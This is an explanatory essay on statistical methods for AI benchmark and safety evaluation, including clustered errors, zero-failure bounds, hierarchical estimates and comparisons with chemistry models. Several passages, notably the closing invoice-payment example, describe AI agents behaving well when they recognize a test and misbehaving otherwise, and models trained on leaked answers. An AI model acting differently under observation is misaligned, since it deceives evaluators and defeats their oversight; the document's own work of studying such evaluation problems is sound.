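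Qiu proposes estimating the correlation ρ between items from the same source using other data, then multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per source. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ estimated from problems outside the test was 0.74. With ten variants per template, the correction multiplies the standard error by 2.77, from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage in the clustered designs rose to 93–98 percent. For SWE-bench Verified, public results from ten earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ.

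The remedy worked less well for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76 percent and the estimates of ρ were much noisier.

Repeated runs can form clusters too. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models in games, with repeated trials of each condition. Intervals computed by resampling whole conditions were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated the trials as independent.

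### Two models on the same items

When two models take the same test, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each item. Items that are hard for both models then add no noise to the comparison. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r SE_A SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. With equal standard errors and an r of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

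Suppose model A passes 16 of 20 items, and model B passes 12 of those 16 and no others. Without pairing, the 95 percent interval for A's 20-point lead runs from about −8 to 48 points. With pairing, it runs from about 2 to 38, so A appears significantly better.

But the two models disagree on only four items. If they were equally good, each of these four would be equally likely to favor either model, and all would favor the same model one time in eight. The exact p-value is therefore 0.125, so the normal interval again overstates the evidence. Pairing was the right choice, but the normal approximation isn't reliable when the models differ on so few items.

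Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that two models should be compared using paired results, but they replace the interval based on a normal approximation with a Bayesian one that models the correlation between the two models. The Bayesian interval did much better than the normal one in their simulations of small tests. Arawjo reports that it performs worse beyond about 125 items, where Miller's simpler method becomes more reasonable.

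Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true difference δ with 80 percent probability at the 5 percent significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference on a single item. In one example, he uses a V of 1/9 and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items. But his assumptions imply a V of 1/12, which gives about 727 items.

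In that example, each item's score is the model's exact probability of a correct answer. If each item is instead scored on one pass-or-fail answer and the other assumptions stay the same, V is 5/12 and the required number of items rises to about 3,600. With 50 items, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more.

### No failures in 20 trials

Safety tests often look for rare failures and find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

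p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 trials, the bound is 13.9 percent, so a system that fails one time in eight could easily have passed. With 100 trials, the bound is 3.0 percent. A quick approximation is 3/n, which means that showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. (These are one-sided bounds. The upper end of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is higher, at about 17 percent for 20 trials.)

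If an evaluator runs four scenarios five times each and the model behaves the same way every time, the 20 runs count as only four trials, and the bound is 53 percent.

The bound applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew the scenarios. If all 20 scenarios are about blackmail, it gives no information about sabotage. In an extreme example, *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors by language models, recorded no failures by Qwen3-7B in one of four conditions with direct prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 2.1 percent. With what the paper calls wrapped prompts, the same model failed more than 90 percent of the time in all four conditions. The first interval was correct for direct prompts but would have been badly wrong as an estimate of the model's failure rate in general.

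### Pulling noisy scores towards the average

An evaluation with several groups of tasks may have only a few items in each. A *hierarchical model* assumes that the groups' true pass rates vary around a common mean, and it uses the other groups to improve each group's estimate. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues use for clustered items, the estimate for a group with Y passes out of N items is

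(Y + dμ) / (N + d)

Here μ is the mean pass rate across groups, and d is larger when the groups are more alike. This has the same effect as adding d imaginary items with a pass rate of μ.

Suppose earlier results suggest a μ of 60 percent and a d of 10, which means that true pass rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 15 points. An agent then takes a test with three groups of tasks:

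| Task group | Passes | Raw score | Hierarchical estimate | Typical error, raw | Typical error, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing | 36 of 40 | 90% | 84% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Web search | 12 of 20 | 60% | 60% | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Databases | 1 of 5 | 20% | 47% | 20.9 | 12.1 |

The typical errors are in percentage points and are averaged over all the groups possible under the model. The database score moves the most because five items provide little evidence. Groups of this size also gain the most accuracy on average.

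But suppose the agent has a specific weakness, such as failing to log in to most databases, and its true pass rate on database items is 10 percent. The hierarchical estimate of 47 percent is then far too high, and its 95 percent interval, 23 to 71 percent, excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval for one pass in five, 4 to 62 percent, includes it. With 40 database items and four passes, the hierarchical estimate would fall to 20 percent, because the data would outweigh the assumption that groups are similar.

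Hierarchical estimates are therefore useful for getting many groups roughly right but risky for finding the one group that fails. An evaluator can report the raw scores beside the adjusted ones and run more items in any group that looks unusual. The example takes d from earlier results because three groups are too few to estimate it reliably.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a related method to repeated runs of a single AI system. With five trials per task, its estimates closely followed those from 80 trials. Because the method uses a mixture of several distributions, it doesn't have to pull every task towards the same average, so it should be less likely to hide a task that differs from the rest.

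### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is an AI model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential items similar to those.

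Suppose a model answers each of 20 items many times and always passes the same 14 and fails the other six. Its benchmark accuracy is 70 percent with almost no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could be from 48 to 85 percent by the Wilson interval. A company that needs an agent for exactly those 20 jobs can use the benchmark accuracy, but most claims about AI models require the generalized accuracy.

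Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across items, suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy.

The report recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which resemble item response theory and treat item difficulties as random draws from a population. On GPQA Diamond, these models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. These narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the items and are only better if those assumptions roughly hold.

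Mixed models can also show how results with the same average score differ. NIST describes two groups of reasoning tasks on which the tested AI models averaged about 83 percent. The models answered each question about simple tables fairly consistently, but some of these questions were much harder than others. Their answers to questions about logical fallacies varied more from one attempt to the next. Repeated runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the fallacy questions, while new questions would improve it more for the tables.

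### Corrections for many comparisons

Ten independent comparisons at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The *Bonferroni correction* limits this chance to at most 5 percent by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be at most 0.005.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank) / m, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Suppose the six smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.014, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.045. All six are significant without a correction. Four are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, since 0.019 is below 0.05 × 4/10, and only the first is significant under Bonferroni.

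Correcting for multiple comparisons makes differences especially hard to detect in small evaluations. In Arawjo's example, a developer must choose among eight AI models and five prompts using 30 items. These make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, one combination would have to beat another on at least 15 of the 30 items without losing on any. If the developer names one combination in advance as the baseline and compares only the other 39 with it, 11 wins without a loss are enough.

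The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when comparisons share items, because their errors are correlated. A permutation test that repeats all the comparisons for each shuffle of the data can account for this correlation.

Before seeing the results, the analyst has to decide which comparisons to correct as a group. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied Benjamini-Hochberg to its main tests and reported secondary tests, such as those for individual safety benchmarks, as exploratory and without correction. This division is reasonable if it was fixed in advance. Otherwise, an analyst could drop weak results from the main group until the rest passed.

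### Conformal prediction intervals

An evaluator may also want an interval for a score that nobody has measured yet. *Conformal prediction* builds one from a prediction method's past errors, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. In the simplest version, the analyst fits the method to some AI models, predicts the scores of others set aside, and records the size of each error.

With 19 models set aside, a 90 percent interval extends above and below the prediction by the 18th-smallest of their errors. If that error is 6 points and the prediction for a new model is 64, the interval is 58 to 70. The new model's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when added to the other 19, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th-smallest of those 19.

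This argument requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information about their errors. It also requires at least nine models for a finite 90 percent interval and 19 for a 95 percent one. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 19 models has about an 8 percent chance of producing a "90 percent" interval that covers fewer than 80 percent of new models.

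A new model that is stronger than all the old ones is not exchangeable with them. In the earlier example, ridge regression predicted 64 for a model with a true score of 80, because it pulled the prediction towards the average of weaker models. The interval of 58 to 70 would miss the true score by ten points. The possible ranks of the model's error were not equally likely, since anyone who knew how strong the model was could have expected an unusually large error.

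The 90 percent intervals that Zeng and Papailiopoulos give for missing benchmark scores also use conformal calibration. They average 27 points wide, which already reflects large errors within the table, but the 90 percent guarantee doesn't extend to a model unlike those in it. An analyst could instead calibrate on past cases where the predicted model was newer than all the models used for fitting. This would probably give wider and more realistic intervals, but they would still depend on the next advance resembling earlier ones.

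### Missing tasks and related models

Suppose the agent in the hierarchical example will also have to make payments, which the test didn't include. The hierarchical model can estimate the pass rate for payment tasks, but with no data on them, its 95 percent interval runs from 30 to 86 percent. Even this wide interval assumes that payments are no more unusual than the other groups. If paying requires a skill that none of the tested tasks used, the true pass rate could easily be zero, and only running some payment tasks would reveal it.

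A shortage of independent AI models is just as hard to fix by calculation. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 11 models from four families to develop measures of benchmark quality, then used those measures to select about a third of the benchmark items. To check that the selection worked for other models, they tested three versions of Qwen2.5 without instruction training. Ranks changed by only one place on average, but the researchers had already used instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 to select the items. The check shows that the selection still works when the training changes, but provides little evidence that it would work for a fifth model family.

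With only four families, even a correct hierarchical model gives a very imprecise estimate of how much families differ. If the family averages are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the observed one. Adding ten more unrelated families would narrow the interval to about 0.7 to 1.6 times the observed standard deviation.

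## Which lessons from chemical models carry over to AI scores?

Most of what chemists learned from failed descriptor models applies to AI scores, because both fields search many predictors with few cases. AI models differ from compounds in ways that weaken the comparison. Their capability scores share a few strong factors, developers can train them on a test, and an evaluator can measure part of the score that an equation is supposed to predict. The comparison is an inference from separate results in the two fields.

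### How the two fields correspond

| In chemistry | In AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | AI model | A compound's structure stays the same, but a developer can update an AI model and keep its name |
| Descriptor | Result on one item, or score on another benchmark | Software calculates most descriptors exactly from the structure, while every score contains measurement error |
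| Activity | Score to be predicted | An item result is part of the full benchmark score, but a descriptor is not part of the activity |
| Chemical series | Model family | Chemists can see kinship in the structures, but AI models may share training data that outsiders don't know about |

The table applies to equations that predict scores across AI models. In a success curve like METR's, the cases are tasks, so a family of similar tasks corresponds to the chemical series.

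The mismatch over activity has the largest practical effect. A chemist's descriptors can't replace a measurement of activity. An evaluator who runs 50 random items has already measured a sample of the full benchmark, and their average is an unbiased estimate that requires no other AI models. So when a fitted equation looks untrustworthy, the evaluator has something to fall back on. (This doesn't help with a benchmark that the new AI model hasn't taken at all.)

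### What carries over

The need to count every predictor searched applies unchanged to AI scores. Kubinyi's threshold for a convincing equation nearly doubled when he repeated the whole search after each shuffle of the data. Similarly, with scores from only five AI models, a search through 132 benchmarks unrelated to the target would typically find a correlation of about 0.97.

The data used to test a model must also play no part in selecting it. About three quarters of Kubinyi's equations for 21 compounds did well in cross-validation, but fewer than 2 percent did well on held-out compounds. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mostly followed this rule when they designed BenchPress, their method for filling in missing benchmark scores. They compared 84 combinations of score transformation and prediction method, and tuned each on scores hidden within the fitting data. But they then used the held-out scores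 to choose among the tuned versions, which breaks the rule. The effect is probably tiny, because the 15 best versions had median errors between 4.62 and 4.67 points.

Predictions from both chemical models and AI scores get worse for cases unlike those used for fitting. *DPRESS* (Clark, 2009) uses this pattern to estimate a separate error for each new compound. The estimate starts from the model's error on the nearest training compound and grows with the distance to it. Clark tested the method on 229 compounds that block an enzyme involved in inflammation, using models built from 75 others. The estimates matched the real spread of errors well, but only if they included the distance.

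BenchPress likewise did worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every AI model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's. When they instead removed every model from the target's company, the evidence that BenchPress did worse was weaker and missed their threshold for significance. Distance between AI models should therefore probably depend on their patterns of scores rather than on who made them.

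Clark warns that a model may do well in cross-validation because the compounds are redundant, not because it predicts well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged different settings of the same AI model for a similar reason, since BenchPress could otherwise have predicted one setting's score almost directly from another's. Merging handles duplicates that share a name, but not AI models that resemble each other for undisclosed reasons.

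An analyst should distrust a coefficient whose sign changes with the sample. Only 18 of the 50 chemical models that Kiralj and Ferreira checked had consistent signs throughout. In Sha and Zhao's benchmark data, the correlation between mathematics and story reasoning was negative in one panel and positive in another. An equation with such a coefficient may still predict well for similar AI models, but a developer shouldn't conclude from a negative coefficient that training a model in mathematics will make it worse at story reasoning.

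### Shared factors let a few predictors go further

With 21 antimycin relatives and 53 descriptors, many equations fitted about equally well, and most of them failed on new compounds. This problem is less severe for AI capability scores. Using two shared factors, BenchPress predicted an AI model's other scores fairly well from five known ones. Two factors were still the best choice in a harder test, where Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted newer models' scores using a table of older models' scores. An evaluator who picks a second-best set of benchmarks as predictors may not lose much accuracy, because other benchmarks contain similar information.

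This is a difference of degree, since some chemical data also have a dominant factor. For example, log P alone explained about 78 percent of the variation in the toxicity of phenols.

Shared factors may not help much in predicting safety scores. In the BenchPress table, a benchmark labeled "Safety" has one of the five weakest links to the general factor. This is weak evidence, because a hard mathematics test, MathArena Apex, is also among the five. Stronger evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' audit, where two agent-safety scores had a correlation of only +0.02 across 18 AI models. An analyst predicting one safety score from others should therefore be as cautious as a chemist with a long list of descriptors.

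### AI models can prepare for a test

Chemists can create selection bias by picking the compounds that do best in an assay (a laboratory test of activity), but the compounds themselves don't change. AI developers, however, can change a model to prepare it for a benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research suggesting that BenchPress's second factor partly reflects how much developers trained each model on the kind of task in a benchmark.

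Such training does little harm to predictions if it makes an AI model better at the whole kind of task. It does more harm when it raises only one score, as leaked answers do, and it can then also undermine an applicability check. A chemist uses a compound's structure to calculate its distance, and nobody can inflate a structure. An evaluator usually uses an AI model's scores instead, so a weak model with leaked answers can look similar to strong ones and pass the check, even though the leak has made the prediction for it unreliable.

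A badly behaved AI model that recognizes a test can likewise look very similar to well-behaved models. Evaluators therefore need evidence beyond the score table, such as newly written test items, information about the training data and a measure of how often the model recognizes a test.

### Chemists extrapolate too

New AI models often outscore every earlier one, so evaluators regularly have to extrapolate. Chemists on drug projects also extrapolate. They deliberately go outside a chemical model's applicability domain, using its predictions to find compounds more active than any they already have.

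In *A decision theoretic approach to model evaluation in computational drug discovery* (2018), Watson, Cortes-Ciriano and colleagues tested how well models handle this, using 25 public data sets of 203 to 5,207 compounds each. They compared two flexible methods, deep neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees), with two simpler ones, ridge regression and linear support vector regression.

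With a random split, random forests had the lowest squared error on nearly every data set, and the two simpler methods never came first. The order reversed when Watson and colleagues fitted the models to the less active compounds and tested them on the more active ones. When they fitted the models to only the least active 40 percent, each of the simpler methods was best at ranking the most active compounds on about half of the data sets.

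One likely reason is that a random forest averages activities from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest in that data. Two of the researchers own stock in a drug-discovery company, but their code and data are public, so others can check the result.

AI evaluators have seen a similar reversal. Bowyer and colleagues compared eight methods, and the one that was most accurate for AI models similar to the source models was among the least accurate for stronger models. That method tends to select items of medium difficulty, and the researchers warn that a much stronger model may pass all of those items while a much weaker one may fail them all.

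The advice to use a simpler equation carries over less well. Ridge regression was among the best methods in chemistry, but on stronger AI models it did far worse than a plain average over random items. These results don't conflict, because Watson and colleagues compared only four methods, all of them fitted equations, and a chemist has no equivalent of the plain average.

Chemists can also extrapolate in small steps, by making a compound slightly outside the range they have already measured, measuring it, refitting the model and then going a little further. A developer can do something similar with versions of an AI model saved during training, but an outside evaluator usually has to wait for the next release, which may be a large step from the last one.

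### New items are easier to get than new AI models

When a chemical model has too few cases, a laboratory can often make more compounds, but evaluators have less control over how many AI models are available to study. The 84 AI models in the BenchPress table come from 13 companies, and four of those companies made 54 of them. Anyone can fine-tune an existing AI model in a hundred ways, but the resulting models would be closely related, like a hundred compounds that differ by one side group.

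New items are often easier to produce, as the fresh mathematics problems in GSM1k showed. METR's longest tasks are an exception, because a professional may need days to measure the length of one. Still, an evaluator with a limited budget will often learn more by running extra items on the new AI model than by trying to improve an equation fitted to old models.

### Does modern machine learning need applicability domains?

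Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* argues that the limits chemists accept on their models' predictions are not inevitable. The company measures the distance between two molecules as, roughly, the share of their structural fragments that only one of them contains. Chemists might accept predictions only for compounds within 0.4 or 0.6 of the nearest training compound. But for common drug targets, the vast majority of drug-like compounds are more than 0.6 away from any tested compound, so a chemist who stays within those limits can explore only a tiny part of what might work.

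Variational AI compares chemical models with image recognition. Two photographs of Persian cats are no more alike, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a Persian cat and one of an electric fan. Yet a standard neural network picks the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for 80.9 percent of images, and it does no worse on images whose pixels are far from those of any training image. Variational AI concludes that better algorithms and more data should also widen the applicability domains of chemical models.

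The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it develops its own prediction algorithm, Enki. Its own data on 37 proteins show that predictions still get much worse away from the training data, with errors of roughly threefold for close compounds and tenfold or more for distant ones. Enki followed much the same trend as the older methods, and the company left for a later post its evidence that domains can widen.

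The image example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, since moving a cat slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. A neural network computes its own features from the pixels, and a new cat may be very close to the training cats in those features. The network might then have an applicability domain that pixel distances can't reveal. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on their rebuilt ImageNet test, even though they chose its images by the original procedure.

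Datasets of AI scores are also much smaller than the ones that made image recognition work. ImageNet has about a million labeled training images, while the BenchPress table has 84 AI models. Fitted equations have so far done badly on AI models stronger than those in their data. More data would help, but evaluators can't easily get more independent AI models.

The best evidence for Variational AI's side comes from a test in which Zeng and Papailiopoulos used GPT-5.5 to predict missing benchmark scores. For each prediction, they gave it the scores of five similar AI models. With the real names of the models and benchmarks included, its median error was 3.50 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. Outside knowledge might therefore widen the range of useful predictions. But with the names hidden, GPT-5.5's error rose to 4.70 points, so its advantage depended on outside knowledge, possibly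 including the published scores. That knowledge would not cover an AI model released after GPT-5.5 was trained.

For now, then, an evaluator who predicts AI scores from other scores does need an applicability domain.

### A check for a capability score

Suppose an evaluator has results for 30 earlier AI models on all 1,000 items of a benchmark. Their full scores range from 25 to 62 percent. To save money, the evaluator runs each new AI model on only 50 random items and uses ridge regression to predict its full score.

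The evaluator first checks whether the new AI model's score falls within the range of earlier scores. The model passes 41 of the 50 core items, or 82 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval from 69 to 90. Even the lower end is above the best earlier score, so the regression would have to extrapolate. The evaluator should discard its prediction and report either the plain average or the corrected estimator that starts from it. Running another 150 random items would cut the standard error of the plain average from about 5.3 points to 2.4. This fallback works only because the core items were chosen at random. If the evaluator had picked them for how well they predict the scores of earlier models, their plain average could be far from the full score.

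An AI model inside the range can still be unusual. Suppose another one passes 25 of the 50 items. The evaluator then looks for its closest match, the earlier AI model that gave the same result, pass or fail, on the most items. *Anchor Points* (2023), which introduced the clustering method of that name, supports this step. It reports that the method's estimates generalize poorly to outlying AI models, but also that comparing results on just ten random items is nearly enough to find a close match.

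To decide how close is close enough, the evaluator finds the closest match for each of the 31 AI models, including the new one. Say the new model agrees with its closest match on 31 of the 50 items, while every other model agrees with its closest match on at least 36. If the new model came from the same population as the rest, it would have the lowest agreement about one time in 31. The new model is probably an outlier, so the evaluator should again use the plain average.

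When a new AI model hasn't been run on a benchmark, there is no plain average to use, but disagreement among prediction methods can be a warning, as it is in chemistry. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined this disagreement with measures of how well the table supports each prediction, such as the number of known scores and the presence of similar models. The 20% of predictions rated most reliable by this combined check had a median error of 1.83 points, compared with 4.6 overall.

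Some of that improvement may come from benchmarks where nearly all AI models score alike, which makes predictions accurate but not very useful. The test also used randomly hidden scores, so it doesn't show whether the check would detect a new model stronger than all the others.

### A check for a safety score

Clark points out that the same mistake can have very different consequences. A drug project that wrongly dismisses a compound as inactive misses an opportunity, but a toxicologist who does so may let a dangerous chemical reach the public. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should be quicker to reject a reassuring safety score than an equally doubtful capability score.

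Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. In 200 test scenarios, the agent misbehaved four times, or 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 5.0. Before looking at the results, the evaluator wrote down four questions:

1. **Do the scenarios resemble the job?** Only 50 of the 200 involve payments. The others are about blackmail and leaked secrets, so the evaluator sets them aside.
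2. **Did the agent recognize the test?** In 30 of the 50 payment scenarios, the agent's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and it behaved well in all 30. In the other 20, it misbehaved three times.
3. **Was the agent able to do harm?** This agent completed 18 of 20 similar but harmless payment tasks, so a lack of skill probably isn't hiding many more failures, as it can on AgentHarm.
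4. **Did the developer train the agent on similar scenarios?** The developer says it did not. If it had, even a perfect score might not carry over, as with Anthropic's training on honeypots.

The most relevant figure is therefore three failures in 20, or 15 percent, with an interval from 5 to 36 percent. This rough estimate could be too high if the 20 scenarios contained stronger temptations than the 30 that the agent recognized, or too low if the agent recognized some of the 20 without mentioning it. Writing down the questions in advance also matters, because an evaluator who tried dozens of ways to divide the 200 scenarios would probably find a group with an alarming failure rate by chance.

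The evaluator should now write more payment scenarios and make them look like ordinary invoices. Another 200 blackmail scenarios would narrow the interval around the 2 percent figure, but the company would still not know how often the agent mishandles payments.
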